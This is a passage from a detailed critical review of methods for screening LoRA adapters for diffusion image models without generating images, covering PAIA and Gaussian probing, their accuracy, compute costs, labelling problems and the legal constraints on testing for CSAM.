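In the adapters with unrelated triggers, the caption word had nothing to do with the subject, as in a simple backdoor where a harmless-looking word brings out unrelated content. PAIA's accuracy on these adapters was 94 percent for celebrities and 92 percent for cartoons, about the same as before.

This is evidence that PAIA doesn't need a meaningful caption, but the adapters in this group also seem to have been easier to test by other methods. The captioning method with a classifier never uses the trigger, yet its accuracy for celebrities rose from 53 to 75 percent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with an unrelated word makes the model memorise its subject more strongly.

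None of these adapters came from someone trying to evade the test. Yuan and colleagues say that deliberate evasion is a different problem that would probably need new methods and slower, more targeted examinations. Their results therefore apply to uploads whose makers described them badly or not at all, and don't measure how well PAIA would perform against deliberate evasion.

### Why PAIA has two times

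PAIA takes less time for each concept after the first one tested on an adapter, because it can reuse the scores for the unrelated pictures. The first test scores both the unrelated and the reference pictures, which took about 483 seconds for celebrities and 485 seconds for cartoons. Each further test on the same adapter took about 54 seconds for celebrities and 57 seconds for cartoons.

Yuan and colleagues say PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods, which roughly matches the shorter time. With the longer time, it is only about two to four times faster than the prompt searches for celebrities, and about six times slower than the captioning methods, which were much less accurate.

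A platform that checks every upload for one concept would need the longer time for each adapter, because one adapter's scores for the unrelated pictures can't be reused for another. Screening 200,000 adapters a month at that speed would occupy about 37 graphics processors continuously, and each additional concept would need about four more. The platform could reduce the load by storing the base model's errors, which don't change between adapters if the pictures, noise and prompts stay the same. A large platform could afford the processors, and it would have no generated images to review.

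### Adapters from CivitAI

Yuan and colleagues also tested PAIA on adapters made by the public. They first collected the descriptions of 100,200 adapters on CivitAI and found that most gave no trigger word. Many of the supplied triggers were not English words. Many also had low CLIP similarity to the adapters' sample pictures, so even a known trigger may reveal little about the content.

For the test, they searched for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with tags such as "celebrity", "anime" and "movie", and downloaded the most popular ones. After removing duplicates and artistic-style adapters, they had 690, although they mention 771 in their summary. They tested each adapter with ten pictures of its concept and ten unrelated pictures.

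| Category | Adapters | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 93.1% | 5.2% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 96.6% | 2.8% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 5.7% |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 8.4% |

The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with testing each adapter on one concept it had learned and one it had not. PAIA missed 33 of the 690 learned concepts and wrongly reported 39 of the 690 others. It did better here than in the controlled test, even though the adapters' makers used their own pictures and settings.

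Part of the improvement may come from the choice of adapters. The most downloaded ones are likely to reproduce their subjects well, so fine-tuning should have clearly changed the denoising errors. Sample pictures posted with an adapter are also often its own output, which the adapted model should denoise with especially low error. If the ten matching pictures included any of these, the test was easier than it would be with independent pictures. Nobody could check most of the training data, so the labels depend on what the uploaders wrote and on manual sorting.

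Many of the mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from *Star Wars* or different subjects by the same creator. Their pictures share features, so learning one can reduce the denoising error on the other. A platform that used PAIA to look for harmful content would probably have the same trouble with harmless adapters whose pictures resemble the target, which are the ones it most needs to classify reliably.

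It is also unclear how well the test would work on newer base models. FLUX.1, the most common base model in the survey by Africa and colleagues, has no separate cross-attention layers to restore to their original state. An examiner could still compare the two models' errors in estimating velocity, but would need another way to limit the prompt's effect in the early half. SDXL does have cross-attention, so PAIA should be easier to adapt to it, but the test's accuracy on SDXL would need to be measured separately.

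### The need for reference pictures

PAIA generates no images, but the examiner must already have images of the concept being tested. These are easy to find for celebrities and cartoon characters. Testing directly for CSAM would require the examiner to possess CSAM, which is illegal for almost everyone.

Sending a platform hashes instead of pictures wouldn't help, because the program has to add noise to the picture's full latent. A court might treat that latent as the picture itself.

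Kale and colleagues say that police forces and reporting hotlines could run the test. PAIA would suit hotlines better than output-based testing, because hotlines may hold the material but may not generate it. A platform could send suspicious adapters to an authorised hotline, which would run the test on its own computers and return only the result. The hotline would need technical staff and permission under its country's law.

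Researchers and child-protection organisations have already divided their work in a similar way. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 images of suspected abuse in LAION, an index of online pictures and captions that developers have used to train image generators. The Observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify the illegal material and report it to law enforcement.

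Even with lawful access to reference pictures, a hotline would have to find out how many it needed and how varied they should be. Yuan and colleagues' experiments only partly address this, because most of their concepts were a single person or character, or a closely related group. CSAM is a broad legal category whose images can have little in common visually. An adapter trained on a narrow part of such a category might improve the denoising of some reference pictures and leave the others unchanged.

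PAIA is better suited to cases where the reference pictures are lawful. Someone who suspects that an adapter imitates them could supply ordinary photographs of their face, and an artist could supply drawings of a character. A positive result would suggest that the adapter had learned the person's likeness, but it wouldn't show whether the training pictures were sexual. To look for a category of illegal images, most organisations need a method that works without examples, such as Suriyakumar and colleagues' Gaussian probing.

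### A proposal that combines several methods

PAIA requires the examiner to name a concept before testing for it. CameraForensics, a company in Bristol, set a mathematics study group the broader problem of identifying which kinds of images probably dominated a model's training data. In the problem statement, ESGI's *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, the company asks for methods that generate no images and require no information about the training process, the generation settings or the intended prompt words. It also distinguishes what a model can produce from what someone trained it to produce, and cites PAIA as a possible starting point.

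The problem statement limits all experiments to publicly available models and to harmless subjects, such as food, vehicles, animals and landscapes, which would serve as proxies for the illegal material in the title. This restriction makes the work lawful and safe to share, but a platform would need further evidence before assuming that accuracy measured on food or vehicles holds for abuse material.

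Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) published the group's answer under the same title. They require that the examiner not generate images from a suspicious model, and that the examiner allow for the possibility that someone has disguised the prompts that bring out its content. They propose a four-layer framework, with layers called embedding analysis, trajectory classification, parameter inspection and neural network encoding.

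The problem statement suggests studying how a concept that dominates the training data appears among a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words or images. Parameter inspection examines the weights themselves, as Duszenko and Bielak did. Neural network encoding generally means compressing a network's weights into a shorter description, as Grävinghoff and colleagues' autoencoder does for adapters.

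Trajectory classification uses the path that a latent follows between pure noise and a finished image. In *Tracing the Roots*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2024) used such paths to decide whether a given image came from a model's training set, the model's own output, or somewhere else. Patterns across the steps helped to separate these cases, and gradient-based features improved the results considerably. If Budd and colleagues' layer worked the same way, it would need candidate images and so would have the same legal problem as PAIA.

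Combining the layers could help if they make different mistakes. For example, an adapter with an unusual rank might be misclassified from its weights, while the rank has little effect on its measured denoising error. But if all four layers responded to the same shortcut, their agreement would give false confidence. Testing this would require running each layer separately and then together on adapters whose training images are known. Budd and colleagues investigated various methods but left controlled experiments on the combined strategy to future work, so they report no accuracy or false positive rate for it.

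## Gaussian probing: the method and its controlled test

Gaussian probing needs labelled adapters, some trained on the target category and some on other things. It needs no pictures of the target category, so an examiner can use it where PAIA would be unlawful.

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn published the method in April 2026 and presented it in July at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), the workshop reviewed submissions anonymously, limited their main text to eight pages, and did not formally publish them. The work has therefore had some outside review, but probably less than a main-conference paper would get.

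### Three requirements

Suriyakumar and colleagues use the term Evaluation without Generation for the general problem of assessing what a model can do without producing outputs. They set three requirements for a method that screens adapters.

The first requirement, non-generative observability, is that the examiner can compute the features from the adapter and the base model alone, without designing prompts, generating outputs or asking people to review anything. PAIA fails it because it also needs reference pictures. Gaussian probing meets it for the features, but training the classifier still requires adapters from the target category.

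The second is scalability. A platform must be able to compute the features for every upload, and the features must be much smaller than the full model weights so that the platform can store and compare them across a large collection.

The third is robustness, which depends on what the features respond to. Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of signal:

- Development artifacts are traces of the training recipe, such as the rank, the learning-rate schedule or the size of the update.
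- Dataset identity is whatever distinguishes one image collection from another, such as its style.
- Content signal comes from the category itself and persists across datasets, training runs and software.

All three can help a classifier score well on a labelled set, but only content signal is safe to rely on. Development artifacts are the least reliable, because an uploader can change them without changing what the adapter does.

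### From random noise to a list of numbers

The procedure has six steps:

1. Load the base model and add the adapter.
2. Draw m arrays of Gaussian noise, each the size of a latent. These are the probes. In the controlled test m was 1,024, and every adapter received the same 1,024 probes.
3. Run the adapted denoiser on each probe for T steps, without a prompt. Each noise estimate updates the latent, which becomes the input to the next step. Suriyakumar and colleagues set T to 30 and used an update rule that adds no new randomness.
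4. Record the activations of the chosen inner layers at every step.
5. Average the recordings over the steps and the probes.
6. Train a linear classifier on the averages from the labelled adapters.

The features of an adapter Δ are therefore

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) · Σⱼ [ (1/T) · Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ) ]

where νⱼ is the j-th probe and H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ) is the list of activations recorded at step t.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the middle block produces 1,280 numbers at each position of an 8 by 8 grid. If the program also averages over the grid, it records 1,280 numbers per step, or about 39 million across all steps and probes. It then reduces these to a single list of 1,280. The list has the same length whatever the adapter's rank and whichever layers it alters, and its values don't depend on how the file splits ΔW between B and A. Gaussian probing therefore avoids two of the problems that made raw weights hard to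 compare.

Suriyakumar and colleagues started with the middle block because of Kwon and colleagues' editing experiments. For SDXL they added a layer from the shrinking half of the U-Net and one from the enlarging half, and for FLUX.1 they recorded both the image tokens and the text tokens. With several layers, they either joined the lists into one or trained a classifier for each layer and combined the outputs using a plain average, a weighted average or a second classifier. These approaches differed only marginally on public adapters.

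Using 1,024 probes with 30 steps each requires 30,720 passes through the denoiser per adapter, though Zewe describes the method as relatively inexpensive. A prompted run uses the denoiser twice per step, so generating a 30-step image takes 60 passes. If that takes three seconds, probing one adapter would take about 26 minutes. Screening 200,000 adapters a month would then occupy about 117 graphics processors, compared with 23 for generating 100 images per adapter. The method saves reviewers' time and avoids producing pictures, but with this many probes it takes more computing power than a modest output-based test. Using fewer probes would reduce the computation proportionally.

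### Why the averages should differ

Suriyakumar and colleagues justify the method with a first-order approximation. If the adapter changes the weights only slightly, the activations shift by roughly

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ · vec(Δ)

Here H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) is the base model's activation for the same probe, and vec(Δ) is all the weight changes in one list. Jₜ is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each recorded activation and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes with that weight.

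In an invented example with two weights and one activation, the Jacobian is (3, 0). One adapter changes the weights by 0.1 and 0.5, and another changes them by 0.1 and −0.5. The weight changes differ greatly, but both adapters shift the activation by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because the second weight has no effect on it. Gaussian probing therefore ignores weight changes that don't affect the model's computation, whereas a classifier that reads the raw weights treats all changes as equally meaningful.

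The features contain the adapted model's activations, not the shift from the base model. This makes no difference to a linear classifier when every adapter has the same base model and probes, because subtracting the base model's average would move every adapter's features by the same amount.

The approximation also shows that the features depend on the training recipe. Doubling a small update roughly doubles the shift, so an adapter trained for longer would usually have a larger shift than one trained briefly on the same pictures. The direction of the shift may still reveal the pictures' content. The method still works for large updates because it measures the activations directly, but the approximation fails and no longer explains them.

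Suriyakumar and colleagues add that, because each update has low rank, the shifts lie in a locally low-dimensional subspace, which would make a linear classifier a natural choice. This argument is weaker, because each adapter has its own few directions and another adapter may use different ones. Weighted sums of four rank-1 matrices can produce any 2 by 2 matrix, so low rank in each adapter doesn't confine a whole collection to a small subspace. Only experiments can show whether adapters trained on the same category shift the activations in similar directions.

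The paper gives two reasons for using Gaussian noise. The first is that it is the denoiser's normal starting point, so the examiner doesn't have to guess what users will type. The second is that the probes contain no information about how the adapter was trained, although the responses still depend on the training recipe. Only the first of the 30 inputs is pure noise, because the adapted model has already altered the others.

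*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that a low-rank update has no effect on an input perpendicular to all of its input directions. Gaussian probing therefore also relies on unprompted runs producing enough inputs along those directions for the adapter to leave a measurable trace.

### What the consistency proposition proves

Suriyakumar and colleagues also prove that, for any adapter, the measured average Φ(Δ) converges to the true average Ψ(Δ) as the number of probes grows. The true average is what the examiner would get from infinitely many probes. The proof uses the law of large numbers and assumes that the activations have finite variance.

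The typical error in the estimated average falls in proportion to the square root of the number of probes. With 1,024 probes it is 1/32 of the spread between single probes, and with 4 probes it is half. Suppose, with invented figures, that an activation has a true average of 0.50 for harmless adapters and 0.60 for target adapters, and that the spread between single probes is 0.8. The error would be 0.025 with 1,024 independent probes, small enough for the difference to show, but 0.4 with 4 probes. If every adapter gets the same probes, much of the error is the same for all of them and cancels when the examiner compares adapters.

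Under the second part of the proposition, a classifier becomes correct as the number of probes grows, provided that a gap separates the true averages of the two classes and the classifier's boundary lies within it. The proposition assumes that this gap exists. If the true averages of target and harmless adapters overlapped, more probes would only measure the overlap more precisely. The proposition also doesn't cover how to find the boundary from a limited number of labelled adapters, which is where classifiers in this field usually go wrong.

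Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested whether the choice of noise arrays matters. They split the probes into subsets of different sizes and trained linear classifiers to tell which subset an average came from. The classifiers failed on all three base models, so a platform shouldn't need to reuse the same noise for every adapter, although doing so is easy.

The recordings can also differ slightly between processors because of rounding. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider this harmless because the rounding noise is unrelated to the category. That holds if adapters from both classes run on the same mix of machines. If one class always ran on different hardware, a classifier could use the rounding differences to tell the classes apart.

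### What "without generation" means

In the paper's procedure, each probe passes through all T denoising steps, and an appendix sets T at 30. This takes the model to the end of generation, or very close to it, although Suriyakumar told Zewe that they never run it "all the way to the end". Africa and colleagues, who reproduced the method with 1,024 probes and an empty prompt, describe it as a full denoising trajectory for each adapter.

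The appendix adds that the program captures activations in passes "up to the layers of interest", which might mean that a pass stops at the last recorded layer. But the program needs each noise estimate to calculate the next input, so it has to complete the first 29 passes, and only the thirtieth could stop early. The latent would then have one step's worth of noise left. If ᾱ were 0.97 at that point, for example, the latent would be about 0.98 times the clean version plus 0.17 times noise, and the decoder would turn it into a recognisable picture.

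The program doesn't have to reach the last step to have something close to a picture. The usual update rule for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL calculates an estimate of the clean latent at every step:

estimated clean latent = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · estimated noise) / √ᾱₜ

Early in the run, this estimate is usually blurry, and it sharpens as the noise decreases. The program computes it whether or not anyone saves it.

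The method certainly omits the decoder, so it never produces pixels. In the abstract submitted to ICML, Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as working "without sampling outputs". That is accurate if an output means a decoded image, but many researchers would call the denoising process sampling.

This could matter legally because a fully denoised latent might count as an image. An unprompted run of a strongly specialized adapter may drift towards its training content, so the last latents from a CSAM adapter could encode an illegal image. A court might decide that a temporary array that nobody can view is not an image, or it might focus on how easily the examiner could have decoded it, so an examiner can't assume that working "without generation" settles the question.

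Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* suggests that federal authorities could create a safe harbor for people who test models for CSAM.

Some related methods adjust the probes to make the classifier more accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this as a legal precaution, because the adjusted probes might happen to be ones that generate CSAM, and searching for such probes might count as intent to generate it. They avoid that problem by using random noise chosen before anyone looks at the adapter.

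An examiner could lower the risk further by recording only the first few steps and stopping while the latent is still mostly noise. There is some reason to think this would work, since Yuan and colleagues found that the early steps separated target pictures from unrelated ones best when they used the original captions. But neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor Africa and colleagues report how accurate Gaussian probing is with the early steps alone. A simple experiment on lawful adapters could measure this.

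### The controlled test

In the controlled test, Suriyakumar and colleagues checked whether the features capture content. They trained 1,000 adapters on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, using all three base models (FLUX.1-dev for FLUX.1).

The harmless images came from seven collections: COCO, Flickr30K, Conceptual Captions, LAION-Aesthetics, OpenImages, Unsplash and WikiArt. They include people, some in suggestive but non-explicit poses, as well as landscapes, objects, fashion and paintings. The adult images came from three collections, including one of video stills and another, Danbooru, of anime-style drawings. Thorn's detection software removed any pictures it flagged as possible CSAM.

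This is a better design than Duszenko and Bielak's adult-content test, which compared explicit drawings with photographs of animals and objects. Here both classes include photographs and artwork, and the harmless class includes people, so a classifier can't score well just by detecting a drawing or a human figure.

Suriyakumar and colleagues chose each adapter's training recipe at random from these values:

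| Setting | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Rank | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| α | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 |
| Training steps | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| Training images | 1, 5, 10, 25, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 |
| Altered part | Text encoder, denoiser, both |

The LoRAs were trained with two common programs, diffusers and kohya. LoRA multiplies each update by α divided by the rank, and both settings were chosen at random, so the multiplier could be anything from 1/64 to 64. Updates were similar in size across the two classes, so a classifier couldn't use size to tell the classes apart.

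For comparison, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a second classifier on raw weights. They compressed each layer's weights to 256 numbers by random projection, which multiplies the weights by a fixed table of random numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between adapters, but no single number in the result has a particular meaning.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, both classifiers were almost perfect on all three base models. Gaussian probing had a slightly lower false positive rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suriyakumar and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit, because adapters made by the public vary in ways the experiment held constant.

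The random splits also made the test easier. Suriyakumar and colleagues drew ten random samples from each adult collection, plus some narrower subsets such as cartoons only. With 1,000 adult adapters and about thirty main samples, dozens of adapters may have been made from the same sample. For most test adapters, the training set would then have included others made from the same sample.

A nearly perfect AUROC also doesn't show that the method works on weakly trained adapters. If the settings were chosen evenly, a quarter of the adapters had only one training step. Suppose a classifier ranked all the others perfectly, gave these scores in the middle, and could only guess which of them were explicit. It would have to guess on only the one pair in sixteen where both adapters had a single training step, so its AUROC would still be about 0.97. Separate scores for each number of steps would show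 how much training an adapter needs before the method can detect it.

### Withholding whole datasets

In the leave-dataset-out test, Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld every adapter trained on either of two collections, one harmless and one adult, and tested the classifiers on those adapters.

Both methods still did well, but the raw weights beat Gaussian probing on two of the three base models:

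| Base model | Ordinary cross-validation | Better method on withheld datasets | Could Gaussian probing tell datasets of the same class apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Both almost perfect | Raw weights | Barely better than guessing |
| SDXL | Both almost perfect | Gaussian probing | To some extent |
| FLUX.1-dev | Both almost perfect | Raw weights | Barely better than guessing |

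There were only three adult collections, so each classifier learned to recognize explicit content from two of them, and its score would depend heavily on which one was left out. When Danbooru was left out, for example, the classifier might have been trained on few drawings. This makes the test harder than ordinary cross-validation, but three collections are too few to represent the variety of adult content on a sharing site.

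### Content or dataset identity

Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that Gaussian probing is nevertheless the better method, because the raw weights owe their advantage to dataset identity. To support this, they trained new classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. Each pair contained two harmless datasets, two adult datasets, or one of each.

They reasoned that features based on dataset identity would separate all three kinds of pair, whereas features based on content would separate only the mixed pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, Gaussian probing matched the second pattern. It separated harmless datasets from adult ones well, but its average AUROC for pairs from the same class was close to 0.5. The raw weights could separate datasets whether or not they belonged to the same class.

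This shows that raw weights contain information about datasets, but not that the classifier in the leave-dataset-out test used it. Features can carry both kinds of signal. Recognising COCO or Flickr30K doesn't help to classify adapters trained on a dataset the classifier has never seen, so if the raw-weight classifier had relied only on recognising particular datasets, it should have done badly in that test.

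Dataset artifacts could still help if several collections of the same class shared them. For example, adult images from different sites might tend to have similar resolutions. But a withheld dataset would still contain these shared artifacts, and they could help either method. The pairwise test can't detect them because they don't distinguish one adult dataset from another.

The SDXL result also doesn't fit the argument well. On SDXL, Gaussian probing could partly separate datasets of the same class, which Suriyakumar and colleagues take as a sign that it used both dataset identity and content. Yet it also outperformed the raw weights on withheld datasets. So on all three base models, the features that did best on withheld datasets could also be used to distinguish datasets. They may simply have preserved more information of every kind.

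Gaussian probing's near-random scores within each class are also surprising. WikiArt consists of artworks, while most of the other harmless collections are mainly photographs. Danbooru consists of drawings, while the video stills are presumably mostly photographic. Features that measure content should reflect such large differences.

Such a response might not show in the harmless average. The seven harmless datasets make 21 pairs, of which six include WikiArt. If Gaussian probing separated those six perfectly and the rest at chance, the average AUROC would be only about 0.64. The three adult datasets make three pairs, of which two include Danbooru. Separating those two perfectly would raise the average to 0.83, well above chance, even with the third pair at chance. So on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, Gaussian probing apparently detected pornography easily but had trouble telling anime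 drawings from the other two adult collections.

Gaussian probing can distinguish harmless subjects under other conditions. Africa and colleagues used it to sort Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters into seven categories, such as birds, scenes and textures, with an AUROC of 0.986. Each adapter had a single subject and was trained for 100 passes over its images, and the training recipes varied less than in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test. The mixed collections and very short runs in that test could have hidden the smaller differences between harmless subjects while leaving a larger difference between pornography and everything else.

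Alternatively, the two classes may have differed in something other than the pictures, such as the captions. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not describe how they prepared the captions. If the harmless images had ordinary descriptions and the adult images had tags or a fixed phrase, the captions could have produced a consistent difference between the classes and little difference within them. Training a few hundred adapters in each class with the same neutral caption would test this.

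Comparing scores for the narrower subsets would also help. Suriyakumar and colleagues made subsets with different levels of nudity but do not report their results separately. A steady rise in score with explicitness across all three adult collections would be better evidence than the pairwise test that the score reflects content. Testing harmless adapters trained only on people in swimwear would show whether the method detects sexual content or just a large amount of bare skin.

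The controlled test shows that it is possible to distinguish adult from harmless adapters without decoding images, even when the training recipe varies widely and the datasets are new. The evidence that Gaussian probing relies more on content than classifying adapters by their raw weights does is weaker. Suriyakumar and colleagues test that claim more directly in a later experiment, where they rescale the weights of public adapters.

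### Adapters that change only the text encoder

An adapter can alter the text encoder, the denoiser or both. If it alters only the text encoder, the denoiser keeps the base model's weights, and its activations may contain no trace of the training. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recorded activations from the text encoder as well.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, combining the two sets of recordings raised recall by 0.282 and the AUROC by 0.067 over the better set alone. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that the denoiser recordings missed the text-encoder-only adapters entirely.

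The size of the gain supports this explanation. If the altered part was chosen evenly, a third of the adapters changed only the text encoder. A classifier that labeled all of these harmless would lose a third of its recall, or 0.333. It would rank pairs at chance only when both adapters were of this kind, which is one pair in nine, so its AUROC would fall by about 0.056. Both figures are close to the reported gains. The AUROC fell only slightly although the classifier probably missed more than a quarter of the explicit adapters, so a platform should check recall before deciding that one set of recordings is enough.

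It is less clear why the denoiser recordings contained so little information. Even an empty prompt passes through the text encoder, so an altered encoder should send the denoiser slightly different vectors. The program may have used the base model's vectors for the empty prompt, or the difference may have been too small to classify. Suriyakumar and colleagues also don't specify what input they gave the text encoder. The encoder takes text, so a noisy latent wouldn't work. An empty prompt would be the obvious choice, but it would produce the same response every time, leaving nothing to average over probes.

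Adding the text encoder helped less on SDXL and FLUX.1. Suriyakumar and colleagues observe that the benefit shrinks as models get larger, but size alone doesn't explain why. If a third of the adapters for those models also changed only the text encoder, the denoiser recordings should have missed them too, unless the altered encoder affected the denoiser more strongly there. A breakdown by altered part for each base model would help explain the difference.

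The gain on a real platform would depend on how people train their adapters. Among 13,224 public adapters with detailed training records, Africa and colleagues found that 49.5 percent were made by training the text encoder. This figure includes adapters that also alter the denoiser, which a platform could still detect from denoiser recordings. The share that alters only the text encoder is probably much smaller than the one-third share in the controlled test, so the average gain would be smaller too. Still, a platform can tell from an adapter's file whether it alters the text encoder, and record the text encoder's activations when it does.

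## Gaussian probing on adapters made by the public

In the controlled test, random training recipes kept rank and learning rate from revealing an adapter's class. Members of the public choose their own recipes, and their settings may differ with the kind of content they make. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on adapters made by the public. One compared harmless and adult-content adapters from CivitAI, and the other added a small number of adapters specialized in CSAM.

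### Labels without training images

CivitAI doesn't publish the images an adapter was trained on, so Suriyakumar and colleagues had to infer each adapter's class. For the harmless class, they downloaded 1,000 adapters at random from the safe-for-work version of the site. They then checked for misplaced adult adapters by searching names and descriptions for keywords and running an image classifier on each adapter's gallery of sample pictures. For the adult class, they searched the main site for sexual keywords and kept an adapter if the classifier judged at least one gallery picture explicit. They also used user reports to label adapters.

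These labels reflect how people advertise and use an adapter, whereas specialization depends on the training images. Gallery pictures also depend on the prompt, the base model and any other adapters loaded. An adapter trained on ordinary portraits can therefore have explicit pictures in its gallery, and one trained on adult content can have none. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the site's own content labels noisy and say that many adapters labelled safe are specialized in adult content.

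Wrong labels limit the score that a perfect method can reach. If a share e of each class has the wrong label, a method that ranked every adapter by its real content would have an AUROC of about 1 − e. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 on the CivitAI adapters. A perfect method could get that score if 7.6 percent of the labels in each class were wrong, but an imperfect method could also get it with correct labels. Checking a random sample of adapters by hand would help separate the two explanations and would be lawful for adult content.

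The labelling procedure also made the test easier by leaving out many borderline cases. The keyword search would miss an adult adapter with a neutral name, and the gallery check would remove a harmless adapter with suggestive sample pictures. The adult and harmless adapters that remained are probably easier to tell apart than those a platform would have to screen.

The number of adapters in the first test is uncertain. Suriyakumar and colleagues report 1,118 for SDXL, but their counts of 493 harmless and 525 adult adapters add up to 1,018. Their summary of training settings covers up to 508 harmless and 547 adult adapters, which matches neither total. The abstract they submitted to ICML gives no sample sizes. An error of this size would hardly change the scores, but it leaves some doubt about which adapters were tested.

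### Training recipes that differ with the content

Many of the files included their training settings. The table gives the median for each class, with the range of the middle half of the adapters in brackets.

| Setting | Harmless | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 (16 to 70) | 64 (32 to 256) |
| α | 16 (8 to 64) | 32 (16 to 256) |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 (0.0001 to 0.0005) | 0.0002 (0.0001 to 0.0005) |
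| Training steps | 1,616 (1,000 to 3,342) | 1,776 (864 to 4,000) |
| Training images | 360 (202 to 1,482) | 590 (220 to 1,260) |
| Passes over the images | 10 (8 to 14) | 10 (8 to 20) |

The ranges overlap too much for any single setting to identify an adapter's class, but a classifier can combine several differences. For example, a quarter of the adult adapters had a rank of 256 or more, while three-quarters of the harmless ones had a rank of 70 or less. The files also included α for 520 of the adult adapters but only 375 of the harmless ones, perhaps because the two groups of makers tended to use different software.

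Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that these recipes gave the adult adapters larger updates. To test whether size alone could predict the label, they described each adapter by one number per layer, the Frobenius norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A classifier that used only these magnitudes did about as well as one that used projected weights, which have 256 numbers per layer. In ordinary cross-validation, projected weights did about as well as Gaussian probing, with an AUROC of 0.920 against 0.924, so the two methods would have seemed equally good without the magnitude check.

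Magnitude is sometimes related to content, however. Africa and colleagues also classified adapters by the magnitudes of their updates in 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Although they had randomized the training recipes, they could distinguish seven kinds of subject from these 16 numbers with an AUROC of 0.850. Some subjects may require larger changes in certain layers than other subjects do. On CivitAI, the different recipes probably explain much of the effect, since Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar magnitudes in both classes when they randomized the recipes themselves.

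### Results after equalizing the magnitudes

Magnitudes alone could predict the label, but the projected-weight classifier could still have relied on other features. To check, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained the projected-weight and Gaussian probing classifiers on unmodified adapters, then tested them on adapters whose magnitudes they had equalized. The AUROC for projected weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, and the false positive rate rose by 20 percent. The AUROC for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

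Gaussian probing also responds to magnitude, so its steady score suggests that the classifier relied mainly on the direction of the shift in activations. This is better evidence of the method's robustness than the controlled test's pairwise comparison of datasets, because the researchers removed a known shortcut and measured the effect. The small improvement may be due to chance.

The size of the drop for projected weights is less certain. Suriyakumar and colleagues report the lower score as 0.832 ± 0.095, an interval of about 0.74 to 0.93 that includes the original 0.920. A fold-by-fold comparison of the two scores would estimate the difference more precisely, but they do not report one. The lower score is still far above guessing, so the projected weights evidently contain useful information besides magnitude.

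The experiment also put the projected weights at a disadvantage that a platform could avoid by equalizing the magnitudes of all its labelled adapters before training the classifier, and of every upload before screening it. The classifier could then not learn to use magnitude. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not report a test of projected weights prepared in this way, so the fragility they found in one simple weight-space classifier may not extend to weight-space screening in general. They tested only this one manipulation and call for research into others.

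### The CSAM trial

For the second test, Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained results for 126 CSAM-specialized adapters across the three base models. Unnamed authorized entities held these adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or any CSAM. The harmless and adult classes contained around 1,000 adapters from CivitAI.

The classifier assigned each adapter to whichever of the three classes, harmless, adult or CSAM, it judged most probable. Over five folds, it assigned every CSAM adapter to the right class:

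| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Probes per adapter | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 512 | 81% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 512 | 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4 | 95% |

Projected weights did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87 for telling CSAM adapters from the other classes and large differences between folds. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to how many numbers represent each adapter. At 256 numbers per layer, an adapter that alters 100 layers needs 25,600. With 70 percent of the adapters used for training, the classifier for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have had only 12 or 13 CSAM adapters to learn from. Duszenko and Bielak's flattened weights failed on their smallest set for the same reason.

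That explanation is plausible, but it makes the comparison less informative about activations. Gaussian probing may have performed better because its lists are shorter, rather than because activations represent content better than weights do. Compressing the weights to a few hundred numbers per adapter would have made the test fairer.

On public adapters for both U-Net models, the best single layer for Gaussian probing was a cross-attention layer in the downsampling half, rather than the middle block. Combining layers improved every reported measure. On FLUX.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues tried six sets of activations, three from image tokens and three from text tokens. All six gave similar results, so the choice of layer may matter less for that model.

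Zewe reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying adapters specialized in CSAM. That figure is the classifier's recall; its accuracy was lower because it wrongly flagged some harmless and adult adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues more carefully describe the results as evidence that the classes are separable in the data they had, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

### How much 126 detections can establish

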